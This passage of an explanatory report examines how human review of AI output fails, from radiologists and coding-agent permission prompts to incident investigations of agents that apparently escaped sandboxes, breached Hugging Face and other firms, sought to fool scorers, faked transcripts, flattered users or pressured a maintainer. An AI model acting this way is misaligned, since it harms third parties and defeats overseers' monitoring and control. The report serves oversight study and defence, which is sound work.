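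The way disagreements arise also favours the radiologists. If the tool points out a clot that a radiologist would have missed and she accepts the correction, the case counts as an agreement, not as a success for the tool. The only disagreements left are those in which she saw the tool's answer and still thought it was wrong. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a 2023 study, avoided this by running a clot detector on 3,316 scans that radiologists had already reported on. The two disagreed on 95 scans, or about 3%. The radiologists had missed 60 clots and the AI 23, and once false positives are included, the AI was right in roughly 70% of the disagreements. Differences in hospitals and software may explain part of the contrast, but how often each side is right in a disagreement clearly depends on whether the radiologist had seen the AI's answer first.

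The answer may also depend on how experts settle the disagreements. When one of the Northwell researchers presented the work at a conference in 2024, AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reported that the tool was right in 23% of disagreements, about twice the later figure.

Override rates from different tools are hardly comparable. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, the software's findings differed from the radiologists' reports on 84% of 650 scans, and the expert who reviewed these disagreements agreed with the original report in all but two. The study counted any difference in the presence, number, size or location of nodules as a disagreement, whereas the clot studies used a yes-or-no question.

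Changes in one hospital's override rate are more informative, but they can have opposite causes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in another large hospital system. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in the first year after it arrived, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the tool was right, or they may have begun to defer to it, and the researchers cannot tell which. To find out, the hospital could have experts re-read a sample of the AI's positive findings that radiologists accepted each year. If the share of false findings rose, deference would be the more likely explanation.

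The software also recorded how often each radiologist inspected the AI's alerts by moving the pointer over them. Radiologists who inspected 8% of alerts and those who inspected 45% both agreed with the AI's positive findings 81% of the time, while those in between agreed 91% of the time. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the tool and the second was vetting it. If so, a department head could not distinguish the two groups by comparing override rates.

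Outcomes can sometimes show who was right, but they are often ambiguous. When a radiologist had reported a clot and the AI had not, neither reported one in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan.

### Permission requests from coding agents

Coding agents usually ask the user before they run a command or change certain files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that the share had reached 97% by August. Users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, so they do not simply accept whatever it proposes. Anthropic suspects that many users approve commands by reflex. But it also accepts that most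 commands are probably safe, and people may reject plans over matters of taste, which hardly apply to commands.

The approval rate covers only the requests that users still see. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An organisation that logs only responses to permission requests would miss much of what its agents do.

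To interpret the 97%, Anthropic then paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

In this setting, a high approval rate did go with inattention. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring both to approve a command would have lowered the classifier's miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%.

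The experiment probably understates how well people can review. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing that the classifier would replace the prompts by default. In March, the company had tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic wrote then that the switch was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. In its August announcement, Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

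Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, since users chose their own mode and may have done riskier work in one than in the other. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

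Users sometimes approve actions without knowing what they will do, even when paying attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without prompts, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

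For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about approval requests and surveyed 115 more. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. A tool that uses past decisions to choose which requests to stop showing could therefore treat a tired user's clicks as permission for everything similar.

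### Sign-off in bulk at Cigna

The time a reviewer spends on each item is the most useful number in some logs. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records from Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. A Cigna algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for a given diagnosis, and sent mismatches to a company doctor for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

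Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on all 300,000 denials, or about 1.2 seconds on each. Five minutes for each would have taken 25,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor said signing off 50 denials took ten seconds, and former employees said the doctors never opened the patients' files. Every month, the company sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

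Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they denied nobody care. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. The former executive who developed the system confirmed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended the system as a cheap way to refuse payments that Cigna had a right to refuse.

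A very short review time can show that no real review took place, but a long one may only mean that the reviewer left the case open while answering email. The recorded time also needs to cover only the review. In Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues' hospital data, the time per scan ran from the doctor's order to the diagnosis, so it included waiting for the scan and in the queue. The average held steady at 3.6 hours while each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, but the radiologists could have halved their reading time without changing that average much.

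Complaints could not substitute for review at Cigna, because the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. At that rate, 300,000 denials would produce about 15,000 appeals and no information about the other 285,000. One patient, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, partly because van Terheyden had no previously documented vitamin D deficiency, which the test was meant to detect. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Most patients would presumably have paid or given up by then, and Cigna's records would have shown an undisputed denial.

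### Warnings that Anthropic's reviewers dismissed

Dismissed alerts are as hard to interpret as approvals. AI companies train their models partly in reinforcement learning environments, practice tasks with automatic scoring. If a model can get a high score by cheating, training may teach it to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automatic review that flagged suspicious environments and left a person to judge each flag. By the spring of 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and flaws were building up faster than staff could fix them or filter them out.

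In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including opportunities to cheat, broken tasks and faulty configuration. An approval log lacks this kind of second check on accepted items, though the check does not give a miss rate by itself.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false positives, which kept flawed environments in training for longer than they should have been. Correct and mistaken dismissals look the same in a log. If managers take a high dismissal rate as proof that the monitor is too sensitive, they may make it less sensitive, and the reviewers' mistakes would then weaken the monitor as well. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also have a second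 person recheck a random sample of dismissals to estimate how often the first reviewer was wrong.

To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. Because the experiment used a high concentration of bad environments, it provides little evidence about the effect of the ones that reviewers wrongly let through, but it does show why wrongly dismissing a flaw can matter long after the review ends.

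### How much review deployed systems get, and how much they need

Most organisations that use AI agents seem to rely on people to judge the output. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. Human evaluation was the main quality check in 74% of the systems, and three-quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

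Pan and colleagues recruited respondents largely through AI events and their own networks, and they caution against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The ten-step figure is probably the most out of date, since developers now leave agents running for hours. The 74% figure measures how many systems depend on human judgement, but not how good that judgement is. *AlphaEval* (2026) gives some reason to doubt its quality. In its survey of 27 AI product companies, about a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products, which makes it hard to say what a reviewer should have caught, and 70% relied on developers to test products as a side task.

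How much review a system needs depends on more than its accuracy. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 16 AI systems audit 750 medical cases and state how confident they were in each verdict. They proposed that a clinician review the cases with the lowest confidence. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. Reaching 76% reliability would require a clinician to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

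The difference comes from how well each system's stated confidence predicted its errors. Chatrath and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using half of the cases, aiming for 81% on that half to leave a margin, and tested it on the other half. If stated confidence had been unrelated to accuracy, reviewers would have had to check nearly half of the cases from a system this accurate. An organisation choosing between two products should ask how well each one identifies its doubtful answers.

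Chatrath and colleagues had no clinicians review cases in this study. They assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so no amount of review could raise reliability above 90%. When they assumed 80% instead, the review burden rose by 23 percentage points. In the experiments described earlier, people corrected far fewer than 90% of the AI's errors, though a clinician who knows that a case is doubtful may do better.

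Pooled figures can also hide poor performance on a particular task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, describes a model that was 92.7% accurate across a set of workflows but only 31.9% accurate at reconciling accounts.

### What people report about their own checking

Surveys can cover checking that nobody logs. Accounting Today's *Humans*, an article on AI mishaps, collects several. In one by the consulting firm McKinsey, 27% of respondents at organisations that use generative AI said employees review all of its content before use. A similar share said employees check 20% or less. Another, by the trend analytics company Exploding Topics, found that only 8% of people regularly verify information from AI.

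These numbers are not comparable because McKinsey's respondents described their whole organisation, while the 8% refers to individuals, including ordinary web users. Managers answering for an organisation may also know its policy better than what staff actually do. The firms ran the surveys themselves, and because they sell advice or data, a striking result is good publicity for them. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to prefer academic surveys that publish their methods.

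Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Code review cannot make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others. Perhaps this is because heavy users hear of more incidents and have more requests to approve.

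Wu and colleagues excluded 251 of their 583 survey responses because the respondents finished suspiciously fast, and another five because the respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. They paid six dollars for each valid response. Surveys with less strict screening may include many careless or automated answers.

Even honest, attentive people misjudge their own work. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them faster when they had taken 19% longer. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study which found that developers did not review AI-labelled code the way they said they did. People also have a reason to overstate their diligence when their employer expects them to check everything.

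Logs can also understate how much checking takes place. Salerno and colleagues also cite research showing that proposed code changes co-written by AI received fewer recorded comments and reviews than changes by people alone, and that teams accepted them faster. Colleagues may have looked less carefully, or developers may have corrected the agent's code before submitting it, which leaves no record of a review. A company could test both explanations by asking developers which of last week's changes they had checked, then having someone else re-examine a sample of those changes.

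Neither method works well for AI use that staff conceal. In a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, 22.4% of professionals said they get permission before using AI, and 21.7% said they do not. Colleagues who receive such work may assume a person wrote it and so have no reason to apply the checks meant for AI output.

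## What incident investigations show

An incident investigation starts from a known failure, whereas logs and surveys describe ordinary review. Investigators work backwards through alerts, messages and decisions to establish which safeguards failed and in what order. They can sometimes explain why nobody acted on a warning, which is impossible to tell from an approval rate.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack by running tens of thousands of AI agents in sandboxes. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Some agents used a shared internal service to exchange messages and reach the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts are OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer technical report it released the same day,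 and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced with the safety organisation Redwood Research.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents:

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some disallowed internet access | The leaders who handled the July security incident remained unaware of the board |
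| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test and its message board | Advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the shared service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and closed the known holes |
| 7 July | The rebuilt service was working | Resumed the hacking tests |
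| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving the shared service's credentials | Began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

In the blog post, OpenAI describes the early response largely as a failure to escalate. One team had seen the message board, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that it existed or why the agents' communication mattered.

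The alert of 27 June complicates that explanation. OpenAI describes it in one paragraph of the technical report, but omits it from that report's table of key events and from the blog post. The on-call responders had worked out that agents were using a shared service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network, but they still advised that the test could continue. Since the responders knew the crucial fact and did not act on it, telling their leaders might not have been enough either.

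OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons. They may have seen little cause for concern because the alert was about agents scanning a network, and signs of hacking are weak evidence of a problem when the agents' task is to hack.

By 5 July the evidence was stronger, but staff treated it as a fault in one service. They repaired the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and resumed the tests. By the end of 8 July, agents had found another way to get online and built a new board.

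Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, argues that each group saw the agents' activity as a different kind of problem. A researcher reading a transcript saw odd model behaviour, a security tool detected suspicious use of credentials, and an infrastructure operator had a broken service to fix. Adding reviewers would not have helped unless someone combined their findings. The earlier example, in which only two of ten reviewers knew that a test server was poorly protected, shows the same problem.

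Singh also compares the restart to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that NASA had come to accept a technical problem by repeatedly judging its risk manageable, a process she called the normalisation of deviance. The comparison fits the order of events at OpenAI, where staff let the tests continue in June and resumed them in July after a worse incident. But it is still a hypothesis, because it rests on two decisions and the reasoning behind them has not been published.

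Under Singh's remedy, which does not depend on the comparison, a safety team would review the findings of both research and security staff, could refuse a restart, and would record its reasons. If an agent crashed the test server at the hypothetical bank, the person approving the restart would have to ask what the agent had been trying to do, as well as whether the server was working again.

OpenAI discovered the break-in at Hugging Face indirectly. The agents' separate activity inside OpenAI's own network triggered the alert of 19 July. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. Nine days had passed since the first intrusion. OpenAI might have taken longer if the agents had left its network alone, although Hugging Face had found an OpenAI server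 name in its records and might have traced the attack itself.

### Safeguards that were missing from the tests

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. These monitors covered many of OpenAI's most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. The tests also lacked the classifiers, the standard instructions and the automatic reviewer of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

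Only some of this was justified. Classifiers would have blocked the hacking that OpenAI wanted to measure, but a monitor that only reads and reports should not have changed the agents' scores. OpenAI says it had concentrated its monitoring on coding work rather than research. The company had at least four relevant safeguards, and all four were absent because the tests were internal research and not a product. This was a common-cause failure, much like the bank's filter that never ran on the test tools.

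OpenAI says that the monitors it had in late August would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate doesn't cover the monitors it had in July. For its review of the incident, OpenAI had used hindsight to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A monitor tends to do well on an incident that helped shape it, but the next incident may look different.

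Even so, the claim is plausible, because the agents reasoned openly about what they were doing. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." According to METR, more than 50 agents joined the main message board within hours of its first message on 8 July. If a monitor had an independent 5% chance of flagging each of 50 agents, it would have had a 92% chance of flagging at least one. That chance would be lower if the monitor had the same blind spot for all of them.

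The weaker part of the argument is the inference that paging staff would have led them to pause the test. Staff received an alert on 27 June, understood much of what it meant and let the test run. An earlier page would have given them more time to act, but would not have ensured that they paused the test.

OpenAI also re-ran the tests with its standard product instructions and software in place, and found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold. Taken at face value, this would reduce 700 attacking agents to about seven. The real effect could be larger or smaller because the agents recruited one another. Seven agents might never have found each other, or one might have posted a method that hundreds of others copied.

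### A 30-minute limit on doubt

OpenAI's monitors page researchers and security engineers at any hour. Under a new rule for the most severe alerts, the responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Pausing is now the default for these alerts, whereas staff previously seem to have needed a reason to stop a test.

Under this rule, the responders on 27 June would probably have had to pause the test, since they had confirmed that the activity was real. However, OpenAI announced the rule for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, and the June alert came from a network security tool. When OpenAI published its report, it was still developing the triggers for escalating other security signals.

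OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so up to an hour could pass before a pause, and agents can do a lot in that time. During the incident, they posted an average of about 550 messages and files an hour. But a pause within an hour would still have been a large improvement on the response on 19 July. In the five hours after the alert at 12:03 UTC, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account, all of which happened after 13:03.

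The case for pausing by default depends on costs. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs $20,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a breach that a pause would prevent costs $20 million. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.1%. It would be worthwhile even for the monitor in the earlier example, where only 0.9% of alerts are real.

It would also cause about 110 needless pauses for each useful one. Researchers would complain, and responders would learn to declare alerts false before the half-hour ran out. Rechecking dismissed alerts, as suggested earlier for Anthropic, could reveal this. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page, which would help when a responder is absent but not when one dismisses an alert too quickly.

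### What METR and Redwood Research could examine

Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI had originally planned two days but invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and analysed two main sets of evidence: the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

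Investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. To check how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

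The outside investigators also gave a more precise account of why the agents attacked. OpenAI says a main reason was to look up solutions online, although it also reports that the agents were preoccupied with how the test would be scored. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed it would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version of the scorer did not.

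Hiding the answers better would not have removed this motive, but fixing the broken tasks might have. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI is now training its agents to report an impossible task or stop.

The investigation's main limitation for studying oversight is its scope. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents and their behaviour. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI conducted its own investigation and whether its planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded the events of May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings for OpenAI,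 but the published account of who knew what, and why the tests resumed, comes only from OpenAI.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, worth about $400,000. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that knowing a report like this might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

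The investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time. One analysis left out a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had no access to the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not re-run it to test their explanations.

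The agents could tamper with the evidence, which is rarely a concern in an industrial accident. In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, an agent had made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but they could not rule out subtler ones, because successful tampering would be hard to see in a transcript.

### Four incidents with different faults

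The OpenAI case involved warnings that staff received but did not act on. Other incidents broke down at different points.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their ideas too readily. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the update had done well in automatic evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, and no test in the release process measured flattery. OpenAI went ahead, withdrew the update within days and later called the release the wrong decision. The testers' warning had reached the people deciding on the release in time, but it was vague, and OpenAI gave more weight to precise measurements of other things. A company could respond to such a warning by delaying the release until it has a test for whatever is bothering the testers.

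In October 2025 an AI system that scans camera footage for guns flagged a student's bag of crisps at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. School security staff looked at the images and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called for support. Officers arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed a 16-year-old. The reviewers were right to cancel the alert, and the case would be recorded as a success in a log of their decisions. The fault lay in the school's communications, because the cancellation did not reach everyone who had received the alert. A simple remedy is to send every cancellation automatically to everyone who received the alert, and to have police confirm that an alert is still active before they approach anyone.

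Nobody at Anthropic noticed when one of its models sent a false tip to the police. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip.

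Most of that delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model submitted it. If so, at most about 19 of the 81 days passed between discovery and notification, and rules requiring faster disclosure would have shortened only that period. To avoid the rest of the delay, Anthropic would have needed to flag form submissions to real websites as they happened, or block them.

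Also in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was assessing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had left internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. A human reviewer stopped the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. This is a counterexample to the experiments in which people missed most hidden defects, because the reviewer succeeded while an AI system was actively trying to get the code accepted. It does not show how often such reviewers succeed, because if a reviewer had accepted similar code and nobody had noticed, there would be no incident to investigate.

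In both July cases, the safeguard that prevented harm came from outside the organisation. Anthropic did not design the police website's spam handling, and the institute did not appoint the project's reviewer, so neither organisation could have counted on these safeguards.

### Why incident counts are not rates

An investigation can establish a sequence of causes and the points where someone could have interrupted it. At OpenAI these included the broken tasks, the flaws in the shared service, the missing monitors, the advice of 27 June and the restart. Changing any one of them might have prevented the breach, so it rarely makes sense to call one of them "the" cause or to divide the blame in percentages.

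An investigation also cannot establish how often such failures happen. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, out of "tens of thousands", so the share could be 2% or 6%. More than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board when the attack began soon joined in. But they were reading and answering one another's messages, so the figure is closer to a single observation than to 533 independent ones. Most of them might have stayed out if the first message had been different.

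Comparing the numbers of incidents at different companies is no easier. The number that the public hears about is

reported incidents = uses × chance of an incident per use × share noticed × share disclosed

Suppose that two companies use AI agents equally often. One has 40 incidents a year, notices 80% of them and publishes all of those. The other has 200, notices 10% and publishes half of those. The public hears of 32 incidents at the first company and 10 at the second, so the first appears about three times as dangerous even though it has one-fifth as many incidents. Fortune reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September 2026. On its own, that number could reflect poor control, good detection or unusual openness.

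A company's own count of incidents can change when it searches again. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search missed some transcripts and that the number of incidents rose from three to four.

Public databases of AI incidents have the same weaknesses and add some of their own. The AI Incident Database, one of the best known, draws largely on press coverage and public submissions, so it probably overrepresents cases with a famous company or a visible victim. Recent months will also look safer than they were, because some incidents become public months later. Nobody could have entered the Philadelphia tip before October, or OpenAI's late May sighting before August. Totals also depend on what counts as a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident, as one for each organisation affected, or as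 700.

These databases are still useful as catalogues. A bank planning its safeguards can check whether each kind of failure listed could happen there, and one well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. To estimate a failure rate, the bank would also need a count of uses, just as aviation authorities compare the number of accidents with the number of flights. According to the AI news site The Decoder, METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. If companies also published how many agents they ran and which ones they monitored, the logs would allow much better estimates.

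Investigators can replay an incident many times to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, though only under the replayed conditions, as OpenAI did when it tested its product instructions. The UK AI Security Institute also replayed its scenario and found that newer Claude models attacked less often. But those models more often said that they were being tested, so their behaviour in a replay may not reliably predict their behaviour in real use.

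### Hindsight and the choice of what to publish

Investigators already know the outcome, and the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't. The testers' unease about GPT-4o illustrates the danger. Suppose that testers feel uneasy about 20 out of 100 model releases, and that five releases turn out badly, all of them among the 20. Every investigation of a bad release would then find an ignored warning, but a company that blocked every release its testers were uneasy about would be wrong three times out of four. Blocking them all might still be a sensible policy, but the investigations alone couldn't show whether it was, because nobody investigates the 15 releases that worried testers and went well.

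The same caution applies to judging the responders of 27 June. If they had seen 200 similar alerts that spring and none had led to harm, their advice was more understandable than it looks now. OpenAI has not published how many such alerts there were. A company could test how much hindsight affects its verdict by showing the original alert, mixed with others that led to no harm, to experienced staff who do not know the outcome. If most of them would also have let the test run, the problem lies in the procedure or the information on the screen, and replacing the responders would change little.

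OpenAI seems to have been undecided about how far to criticise its own response. It wrote in the technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post it wrote that they "should have", which concedes a fault.

Organisations also choose what to publish. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents and contains less technical evidence than Hugging Face's own account. METR partly fills the first gap by reporting that OpenAI told the agents to use only one specified weakness and warned them that other approaches would fail. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) names none of the affected organisations and gives less detail than it otherwise would,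 partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing flaws in their systems. Those are good reasons, but the omissions leave outsiders unable to check Anthropic's judgement that the cases had minimal impact. The Philadelphia case is easier to check because the police searched their own records and made a statement.

Incidents that harm someone outside the company are the most likely to become public and the easiest to verify. Near misses inside a company are less likely to become public and harder to verify, although Scott Sagan's history of nuclear weapons suggests that they can be the most informative.

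Until outsiders can examine companies' decisions as well as their agents, readers can give more weight to statements that go against a company's interests. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that its responders knew about the message board on 27 June and let the test continue, so that admission is probably accurate. Its claim that the current monitors would have caught the agents a day earlier is much more favourable to the company, and no one outside OpenAI has published a test of it.

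## What searches of past records found

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for anything similar. By the next day it had found three break-ins that nobody at the company had known about.

A retrospective search looks for failures that set off no alarm. The records are usually transcripts, which store an AI system's instructions, reasoning and actions. There are normally far too many for people to read, so the organisation searches them in stages. It decides which transcripts to include, a filter that uses little compute discards most of them, a language model examines the rest, and people read the few that it flags. If one stage misses a failure, later stages cannot catch it. As long as the organisation keeps the transcripts, it can search them again with a different question.

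### Three searches of Anthropic's hacking tests

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden text. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It turned up six runs that affected three organisations:

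- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's systems.
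- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not detected the break-ins either.

Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and used AI agents for the first search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while assembling files for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine. Anthropic (2026) disclosed this incident on 9 September, along with the results of a much wider search.

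| Search | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | 141,006 test runs | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August, after staff gathered files for METR | Transcripts that the first search had missed | A fourth incident, in one run |
| After the fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts | The same four incidents and nothing as severe |

Anthropic began the wide search only after finding the fourth incident, although the headlines of SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* both suggest that the search made the discovery. Finding the four incidents again was a fairly easy test of the search, because its designers already knew about all of them.

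The wide search covered all the transcripts of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, along with many other tests and training tasks. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and kept 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. People spending five minutes on each would have needed about 767,000 hours, a year's work for more than 400 staff. Five minutes would have allowed only a skim, because each of the runs behind the four incidents contained between 10 and 34 hours of the model's work.

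The searches do not give a reliable failure rate. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the denominator includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet. If only 1,000 of those runs had open access, the rate among them would be one in 167. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes as though all 141,006 runs had open access, which goes further than Anthropic's own statement. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter of 2 September that Anthropic had not fully answered which period, models and kinds of test the runs covered, or whether it could now confirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident a week later.

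### One false assumption behind several safeguards

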